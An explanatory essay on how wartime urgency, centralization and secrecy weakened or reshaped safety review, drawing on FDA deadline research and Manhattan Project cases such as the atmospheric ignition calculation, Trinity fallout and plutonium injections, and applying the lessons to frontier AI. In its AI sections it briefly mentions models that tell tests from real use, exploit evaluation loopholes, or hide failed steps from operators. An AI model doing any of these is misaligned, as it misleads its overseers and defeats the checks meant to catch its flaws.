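# Wartime mobilization and the suspension of safety review for strategic technologies

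## What is safety review, and what can a war do to it?

Safety review is any check on whether a technology could cause unintended harm. It can happen before or after the technology goes into use, and it may be done by the builders, a regulator or outsiders. In peacetime, regulators read the results of drug trials, inspectors examine aircraft, and scientists publish their methods so that others can test them. Governments that believed a technology could decide a war have often hurried its development, put it under a single command and kept it secret. Officials sometimes dropped safety review, sometimes moved it inside the secret programme, and in some cases made it stricter. The question of what happens to safety review now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where most of the checks are recent and many are voluntary.

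### The terms

A strategic technology is one that a state believes could decide a war or its standing among rivals. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) starts from the common usage, in which "strategic" describes whatever deserves attention at the highest levels of the state, and criticizes the use of the word to push people's own agendas. For the history of safety review, the belief matters more than its accuracy, because officials waive checks on technologies they think are decisive, even if they are wrong.

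Mobilization means redirecting a country's money, industry, science and law to a war effort. It can begin well before any fighting. The US military's handbook *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010) applies the term to "war or other emergencies", which could include preparing for a war that a government expects.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may not be one this year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, also defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of computing power. The AI powers are the states whose companies or agencies develop frontier models, chiefly the United States and China.

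Misaligned AI pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that whose intentions count depends on the context. The narrower definition is easier to apply in wartime. Under it, a targeting system that does what its army wants is not misaligned, even if the results are terrible for the other side, but a planning system is misaligned if it hides a failed step from its operators because its training rewarded reports of success.

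### What each part of review catches

War can take away independent evaluation, publication and outside scrutiny, and these do different work.

Independent evaluation means review by people who do not answer to those building or buying the technology. For example, a company that develops a drug submits its trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff can refuse approval. Independent reviewers catch problems that a builder has reason to overlook, because a firm that has spent ten years on a molecule will tend to interpret an ambiguous side effect favorably. Independence comes in degrees, however. Fees from drug makers covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA was spending on new-drug reviews in 2008, according to *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* (KFF Health News).

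Publication lets readers with other data and other motives catch errors that a team cannot see for itself. The same news report describes an example. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a journal article on drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. About 14% of them later had severe safety problems, against 3% of other drugs. FDA staff checked the numbers and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted he had missed four or five of the most serious warnings, replied that the agency had missed plenty itself, and put the raw data online for anyone to check. The corrected figures were 15% and 5%, so the main finding still held after this exchange, but the gap had shrunk from nearly fivefold to threefold.

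Outside scrutiny is questioning by legislatures, courts, the press, other scientists and the public. In March 2005 a Senate committee held hearings on drug safety and took testimony from Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) cites that testimony in describing the bargain behind the FDA's deadlines, in which industry paid fees and the agency promised quicker decisions. Senators at a hearing can ask why the agency works to a deadline at all, who gains from it, and whether the law should change. These questions are separate from rechecking a trial, and even a perfectly competent evaluator might never raise them.

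A government can remove one of these and keep another. A secret programme could give independent evaluators security clearances and still publish nothing. A company can also publish its own test results without letting outsiders run any tests.

### How speed, centralization and classification act on review

Faster review leaves less time for testing and reconsideration. The FDA's deadlines show this unusually clearly because Congress imposed them on an agency that had previously had none. A 1992 law set deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve (later ten) for most others, and tied the agency's fee income to meeting them. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. For priority drugs, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth. They also followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved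 in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

A deadline, on their account, limits the time an agency has to gather information and deliberate. It also changes what officials fear. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and penalized quickly, whereas the harm from a poor decision emerges over years and may never be measured. A wartime minister presumably feels this pressure more strongly, since a weapon's late arrival is easier to see on the battlefield than a hidden defect.

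The drug evidence is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cleaned the data, added variables they thought the original analysis had omitted, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the answer, though that does not make the reply wrong. Research on informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, does support the general idea that deadlines can harm safety. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li studied these deadlines in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of all approvals, more than double the average for any other month, and drugs approved in these rushes had more serious adverse effects. The researchers checked whether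 the December drugs were simply harder cases and found no sign of it.

They also concede that if regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed review could leave the public better off despite the extra harm. This possibility matters more in a war, when delay may itself kill people. Rushing probably lowers the quality of review, but the size of the effect is uncertain and all the evidence is from peacetime.

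Centralization puts those who build a technology and those who judge its safety under one authority. The US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, worked this way for two decades. A 1954 law required it to continue the nuclear weapons programme, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over its regulatory work. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the agency's rules on reactor safety, radiation and the siting of plants were too lax. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. By then, according to the NRC's history, both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

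The NRC is describing its own origins and has an interest in the conclusion, but that does not easily explain why the industry's supporters agreed. An official responsible for both a project's schedule and its safety has to settle any conflict between them privately, and nobody else has the standing to reopen the decision. Correcting this arrangement took twenty years, even in peacetime and with critics free to speak. The correction was also partial, since the NRC says it regulates only civilian nuclear activities.

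Classification, the legal restriction of information to people the government has cleared to see it, reduces the number of people who can find an error. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes what amounts to a controlled comparison. Wartime nuclear reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and British and German scientists both ruled out graphite because they had measured its properties wrongly. The British recovered because the Americans told them of their mistake. The Germans never found out and stayed with heavy water, for which they had a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

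That was an engineering error, but a safety error can go undetected in the same way. The case also shows why governments want secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish the American work on graphite, to keep the results from Germany. A government that classifies its research leaves its rivals' mistakes uncorrected, but also its own. Publication doesn't guarantee correction either. Ord notes that Soviet scientists openly published work on moderators and that other countries seem not to have noticed.

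Compartmentalization also limits each cleared person to the information needed for his or her own task, so two people may each hold half the evidence of a fault and never share it with each other.

### Waived, shortened, moved inside, strengthened

Under these pressures, officials may do one of four things to a safety check. They may waive it. They may shorten it by allowing less time, fewer tests or a smaller sample. They may move it inside the programme, whose own staff then carry it out in secret. Or they may strengthen it, because a defective product injures their own troops and workers, and a government at war has money and legal powers that it lacked before.

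It makes sense to sort cases by individual check rather than by programme. A project's managers might shorten its flight tests while tightening protection for its factory workers, and a single verdict on the project would hide both changes. The sorting also needs a baseline drawn from earlier requirements, because a wartime test that looks thin by modern standards may have been more than anyone required five years earlier, and would then count as strengthening.

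Reviews that move inside are the hardest to judge, because outsiders cannot tell them from waived reviews until somebody opens the files. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, checked in secret whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Ord complains that nobody outside reviewed the calculation and that those who did it wanted the bomb for their country. He suggests two remedies that would have preserved secrecy: a "red team" told to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of scientists working through the problem from scratch. A review that has moved inside may therefore keep some independence or none.

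### The claim about AI, step by step

The worry about AI and war is a chain of four claims. An AI power goes to war. Because of the war, its frontier models lose independent evaluation, publication or outside scrutiny. As a result, a misaligned model that review would have caught goes into use. The model then does harm that is hard to undo.

Written as probabilities, with W for the war, L for the loss of review, M for the missed model and H for the lasting harm, the risk is

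P(W) × P(L given W) × P(M given W and L) × P(H given W, L and M).

If, for illustration, each term were one half, the product would be one sixteenth, or about 6%. A chain of individually plausible steps can therefore lead to a fairly unlikely outcome, though even a modest probability may deserve attention when the harm would be very large.

Each link needs its own evidence. The chance of a war is a matter for students of international politics. Whether a war would remove safety review is a question about law and how governments have behaved, and the answer also depends on how much review existed before the war. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for activities such as reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Its assessment explicitly excludes military uses of AI, so it provides little more than a peacetime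 baseline.

Suppressing safety review lets a dangerous model through only if the review would have caught it, so proof that wartime governments suppress review would not by itself establish that harm. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, since models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This could mean that losing such tests would matter little, or that weak tests make it more important to have many different people examine a model. Settling the question requires evidence about AI evaluation itself, which the historical record cannot provide.

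"Hard to undo" can also mean different things. A mistaken strike is irreversible for the people it kills, but the army can withdraw the system the next morning. Loss of control is much worse. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The World Internet Conference lists it among the catastrophic risks, which it describes as difficult to reverse, and says the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood. Evidence of harm from systems that an army can still withdraw is therefore not evidence for loss of control.

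### Reasoning from a few cases

Researchers studying drug review deadlines had hundreds of approvals to compare, and they still disagree about the result. Anyone studying wartime technology has only a handful of programmes, mostly famous ones. Few historians study programmes that kept their reviews and produced nothing remarkable, or programmes that skipped a review without bad consequences. Secrecy distorts the sample further, because a review may seem never to have happened if all its records are classified.

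No one can observe the same programme in peacetime. If the United States had built an atomic bomb without a war, it might have reviewed the work more thoroughly, or about as little, given how few rules for such work existed. Competition can also lead to less review, even in peacetime. Bengio and colleagues use "race to the bottom" for competition that drives rivals to cut safety precautions step by step.

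Ord is somewhat more hopeful about learning from the bomb, calling it "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it. But the attempts were hardly independent, since the British and American programmes effectively merged and Soviet spies copied from both. Ord also warns against treating the bomb as a template for later technologies. The differences he lists include that the world was not on the brink of total war in 2022, and that companies may do much of the work that national programmes did then. A war between AI powers would remove the first difference, but companies would keep their role, at least at the start.

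The better evidence comes from comparing one agency before and during a war, two checks inside one programme, or two countries facing the same technical problem, as with graphite. Such comparisons can show that a mechanism is real and something about the conditions in which it operates, but the known cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often wars remove safety review.

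## Which safety checks did the Manhattan Project keep, and which did it lose?

The Manhattan Project carried out some safety checks thoroughly and neglected others, although all of them came under the same command, deadline and secrecy rules. Planners at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, expected to have enough uranium and plutonium for a weapon in about two years, and they counted every month of delay after that as a loss to the war effort. Physicists had stopped publishing on fission and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, so any checking had to come from inside the project.

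### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how a bomb might behave. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything yet seen on earth. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to repeat the reaction, it could spread around the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group and later ran Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. According to Compton's memoir, as recounted in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to rule the danger out.

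Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who was also at Berkeley, immediately began the calculation, as he recalled in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. At Los Alamos, Teller then assigned the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski.

Konopinski, Teller and a technician, Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in report LA-602, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei add energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air loses it. The air loses energy when nuclei pass it to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Wherever the physics was uncertain, the three men deliberately exaggerated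 the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, that each fusion releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the most any likely reaction would yield, and that all this energy stays where it is produced.

The energy loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature, but the ratio of loss to gain, called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. (Physicists often express temperatures as energies; 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees.) No bomb could reach that point, because it would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. In such a large volume, the electrons would also lose extra energy to the light passing through it. Early wartime calculations had also found that the nitrogen reaction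 would fall short of sustaining itself, by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV, which is about a hundred times the temperature that the physicists thought would start a fusion reaction in deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

LA-602 nevertheless ends by conceding that it cannot exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it calls for further work because the argument is complex and has no satisfactory basis in experiment. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) dates the report to 14 August 1946, by which time the United States had set off five nuclear explosions. People sometimes quote the ending as a warning that the project ignored before Trinity, the first test of the bomb, but that test took place on 16 July 1945, more than a year earlier. Because of its late date, the report also cannot show how much of the argument was on paper before Trinity. Bethe remembered the matter as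 "absolutely clear" by the time of the test, which is plausible given the early calculations, but he was recalling it 46 years later.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan reports the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

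Bethe later rejected the whole story, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Writing in Nautilus, Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview really took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The surviving calculation, LA-602, gives another reason for doubt. It compares energy gained with energy lost, and getting a probability of three in a million from a ratio of 1.6 or 60 would require a further argument about how likely the physicists were to be wrong. Compton may well have had some threshold in mind, but he could not have used LA-602 to determine whether the project met it.

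Bethe told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. If that is right, the review failed because its results never properly reached the senior official to whom Oppenheimer had first brought the problem.

### What secrecy and haste did to the review

Bethe later said that he had not thought about ignition while watching Trinity, and agreed that he had been completely certain it would not happen. He had worried that the initiator, which he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Soon after the war he had been a little more guarded in public, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

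Ord criticizes the lack of outside review, noting that a typical academic paper gets more of it than this calculation did. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* instead treats the episode as admirable care in the middle of a wartime race, since some of the best physicists alive did the calculations and reviewed them together. The essay seems right about the effort, but Ord has the better case on independence, because everyone who checked the result worked for the project.

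In Germany, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit and getting no final answer. The Americans pursued their version of the question until they had an answer, although Germany had less reason to persist because it had mostly given up on building a bomb.

Of the four outcomes, the ignition review is an example of review that moved inside. Haste and secrecy then weakened it. The project moved too quickly to do the experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before Trinity. Physicists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, did so only in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose. For security reasons, their superiors did not tell them directly why the measurements were needed.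 The reaction proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed, so the report's deliberate overestimate had erred on the side of safety.

Secrecy kept outsiders from reading the wartime review of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe published an article on the question in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, but the government kept the report, LA-602, classified until 1973, according to Roger Batzel, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the same journal. His physics was poor, but officials asked Livermore to look again. Batzel replied in December that his staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion with reaction rates well above the measured ones, and that the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. This check was more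 thorough than the wartime one, though weapons scientists again carried it out.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Bethe's certainty raises a general problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

An expert who calculates a risk supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is then one in a thousand. The sum is

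0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A claim of impossibility sets P(X|A) to zero and leaves the second term untouched, so Bethe could be right that a sound argument excluded ignition and an outsider could still reasonably assign it some probability.

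The formula also shows how demanding Compton's reported threshold would have been. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%. If it was exactly 1%, keeping the total risk to three in a million would require the chance of ignition, given a flawed argument, to be no more than three in ten thousand. Physicists had some grounds for an estimate that low. Only a large error in the dangerous direction would have mattered, and, as Batzel pointed out, the hot nitrogen in stars has had billions of years to react and shows no sign of burning unexpectedly fast. These points don't give a precise number, but they do mean that a flaw in LA-602 would not have made ignition likely.

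To gauge how often such arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the argument was meant to bound. Two outside researchers found and repaired a gap in it after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate was even lower. Publishing the analysis led to the correction, but too late to have prevented an accident.

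On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (Ord says 5), but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would contribute to the yield, but the lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but left out an important reaction.

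Ord argues that if top weapons scientists could make this error in 1954, with more time and more knowledge of fusion, their predecessors could have made one in 1942. The comparison is partly fair. The Bravo designers made a best estimate, which can miss in either direction, whereas LA-602 calculated an upper limit using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. An upper limit protects against wrong values for known reactions, but less well against a reaction that nobody has thought of, which was the error at Bravo. One famous failure also cannot give a failure rate, because that requires counting the yields that the laboratories predicted correctly.

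A second argument greatly reduces the risk if it is independent of the first. In the worked example, another team with its own one in a thousand chance of error would bring the chance that both arguments fail down to one in a million, and the total risk to about two in a billion. If both teams had learned to treat lithium-7 as inert, the second argument would reduce the risk very little. Compartmentalization might keep two teams apart, but it does not give them different training or loyalties.

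### Checks that the project kept

The project took more care over hazards that threatened its own workers and plants. In 1942 Compton's laboratory in Chicago set up a health division under Robert Stone, a radiologist. Its staff monitored workers' exposure, tested their blood and studied the effects of radiation on animals. They started from an exposure limit that American radiation experts had recommended in the 1930s, but had to devise protection against plutonium, a new element for which no standard existed. This was a stronger check than employers had made before, but it was internal, since the doctors worked for the project and could not publish their findings.

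Choosing Hanford, in Washington State, also improved safety. The project first planned to build its large plutonium reactors in Tennessee, but General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, and engineers from DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the reactors, worried about an accident so close to the city of Knoxville. They chose a thinly populated stretch of the Columbia River, and the Army removed the people who lived there. Distance also made the plant easier to hide, so the site served both safety and secrecy. The two later conflicted when Hanford's plants released radioactive iodine over farms and towns downwind, and the neighbours learned the extent only after the government released documents in 1986.

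DuPont's engineers insisted on spare capacity inside the reactor and built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had called for. Some of the physicists resented the extra work. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor reached power but lost it within hours. Xenon-135, a fission product, had built up and was absorbing neutrons, which it does strongly enough that it can stop the chain reaction. Operators overcame the effect by loading uranium into the spare channels.

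This margin is a safety check only in a loose sense, because it protected the schedule more than anyone's health. But it shows that builders in a great hurry will keep a precaution when the failure it guards against would hurt them directly. It also came from people who did not share the physicists' confidence in their own figures. Ord observes that a scientist may use "conservative" to mean that nothing dramatic will happen, while an engineer may use it to mean that things may go worse than expected. DuPont had the authority to build for worse-than-expected results, even within a secret programme.

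### Checks that the project lost

At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, secrecy nearly caused an accident. Enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, and water lowers the amount needed by slowing neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The plant's staff didn't know this and were storing uranium in solution. Army officers had told them as little as possible about the bomb, and the physicists who understood the danger were at Los Alamos.

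Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described a safety problem at the Oak Ridge plant in a lecture three decades later. His colleague Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. Feynman was told to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material behaved. The officer in charge agreed, and engineers changed the plant. Feynman was a practised storyteller and may have improved the account over the years, but compartmentalization would be expected to cause the kind of problem he describes. The project had in effect waived the relevant check at first, then created it internally. More time would not have helped the Oak Ridge staff, because they lacked a fact that others in the project already had.

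The Army never warned the people living near the Trinity site. Project scientists had known since 1943 that a bomb could leave the ground around it dangerously radioactive. Before the test, the Army stationed radiation monitors in the area and prepared to evacuate residents if readings rose too high. Afterwards it announced that an ammunition store had exploded. Families kept drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from their cows while fallout settled around them. The monitors measured radiation outdoors but did not establish how much radioactive material the families swallowed. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves to hold any future test much farther from people.

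For the Trinity test, the Manhattan Project took over part of the safety check itself and waived the rest. Its radiation monitoring and evacuation plan were real precautions, but nearby residents could not take their own because the test was kept secret from them. Haste also contributed to their exposure. Groves wanted the test done in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, although the project's weather forecaster had preferred later dates.

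The project's doctors also injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body excretes it, so that they could estimate a worker's exposure from a urine sample. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed to examine such cases, reported in 1995 that doctors had injected 18 people between 1945 and 1947. The patients could expect no medical benefit, and the committee found that, with one possible exception, they had not been told what was being done to them. The doctors thus strengthened the monitoring of workers by waiving another safety check, the patients' consent. Consent was easy to set aside because it rested more on professional custom than on law.

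The need to protect workers quickly may explain the first three injections, but not the other 15, which took place after Japan had surrendered. Secrecy also continued after the military reason for it had ended. In 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission advised keeping experiments on humans classified because disclosure might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

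## What happened to publication and outside scrutiny in wartime?

Physicists began to withhold their own work on nuclear fission before any government told them to. A few refugees in New York asked for silence early in 1939, and by the summer of 1940 a voluntary committee of scientists had imposed it across the United States. The government then took over this system, which was already working. Officials later kept out Congress, the courts and the press, sometimes for military reasons and sometimes because they feared criticism.

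### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after he fled the Nazis for England. In such a reaction, a neutron hits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that hit other nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

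When Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939, he immediately wanted to keep research on a chain reaction secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said the chance of a chain reaction was remote, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard tells the story in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*. He adds that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. DuPont's engineers later had a similar disagreement with the physicists at Hanford.

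By mid-March 1939 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, working at Columbia, had evidence that fission releases neutrons. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the two physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority view because "after all this is a democracy".

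Fermi's consent did not last long. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had reported the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March, and once Fermi heard of it, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also thought that if the Americans stopped publishing, Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them, because the Americans would still see the French results while the French would not see theirs.

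Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. This would have preserved some of the checking that publication allows, at least among physicists in those countries. Two prominent British physicists, the editor of the *Physical Review*, a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr all agreed to help.

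Joliot-Curie refused because, according to Weart, he believed in the international fellowship of science and doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of German hands. His team also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. The request was unconvincing because it seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Paris in February without mentioning secrecy. The French had also read a press release that wrongly credited the Washington group with the discovery.

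George Pegram, the head of the physics department, then had the Columbia papers published, partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who already knew the results. Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a pledge of secrecy.

*Nature* printed the second French paper on 22 April. It put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5) and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. That probably overstates what success would have achieved. A pact might have delayed the German letters, but it could not have hidden the idea. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (*Nuclear Fission*) point out that the possibility of a bomb was common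 knowledge in 1939, and Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

### From a voluntary committee to state control

Physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing when war broke out in September 1939, while those in the neutral United States continued. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor built of uranium and graphite would probably work. He asked the *Physical Review* to hold it, and had Albert Einstein warn the White House that the paper would appear unless somebody intervened. The warning led to a meeting where an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary, but the government would do nothing itself.

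Szilard therefore went from author to author. When Fermi measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, Szilard proposed withholding the figure and Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft about making a new fissionable element, plutonium, out of ordinary uranium. Weart calls the draft a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner had not realized it. Turner agreed to delay publication, but the matter came up only because he had happened to ask Szilard. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley scientists that described the first step of the same process. They had not connected their work with fission bombs.

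Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and as France collapsed, a formal review system became acceptable. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific body outside the government. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, an editor with a doubtful paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it among a few specialists and told the editor what they thought. Harmless papers appeared as usual, and physicists whose papers were withheld could expect to publish them later with the original date attached. Nobody was legally obliged to comply, but within weeks the committee had stopped sensitive publication. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six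 months earlier.

The committee was asked to judge whether a paper was dangerous to print, not whether it was correct. Still, a withheld paper had a few expert readers, and its author knew who they were. That changed as the federal government took over. From June 1940 a new agency, the National Defense Research Committee, supervised uranium research and paid universities to do it under contract. The Army took charge in 1942 and compartmentalized the work. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. Finally, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it came into existence, whoever had produced it, whereas in 1939 Fermi had treated secrecy as a matter for a majority vote among three people. Disclosing such information with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

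### What silence gained and what it cost

The graphite figure is the best evidence that self-censorship worked. Weart thinks publishing it might have changed the course of the war by correcting Germany's mistaken measurement. Ord is less sure, since the Germans had overlooked the published Soviet work. Turner's paper is a weaker case, because German scientists had worked out the plutonium route by July 1940, only weeks after Turner wrote. The Soviet Union learned of the route from spies in 1943, so withholding the paper may mainly have delayed a future ally.

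Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, was unsure whether to publish his method for calculating the critical mass, but he did. The critical mass is the smallest quantity of material that can sustain a chain reaction. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that two Soviet physicists used the method to estimate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium. The German invasion in June 1941 then stopped their work.

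A lack of publications could also reveal secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart research. *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography from Scientific Russia, recounts this episode, and the Nuclear Museum's timeline of his life also dates the letter to 1942. Ord dates the Soviet discovery of the silence to 1940, which is too early for this episode. The difference may be due to a separate clue from 1940, when Flerov and a colleague announced that uranium sometimes splits by itself and no American responded. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, relays a claim that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets, but notes that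 the Nazi–Soviet pact gave Americans another reason to ignore the paper.

The importance of Flerov's letter is easy to overstate, because the missing articles confirmed something the Soviet government had better reasons to suspect. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb by October 1941, months before he wrote, and nobody in Moscow acted on it. According to Holloway, the directive Stalin signed in September 1942 followed intelligence about German work.

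Secrecy probably did more damage inside the American programme. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's Uranium Committee, received the same British report in 1941 and filed it without showing it to his scientists. The programme lost months before Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Briggs had earlier tried to exclude Szilard and Fermi from a meeting about their own research because the subject was secret.

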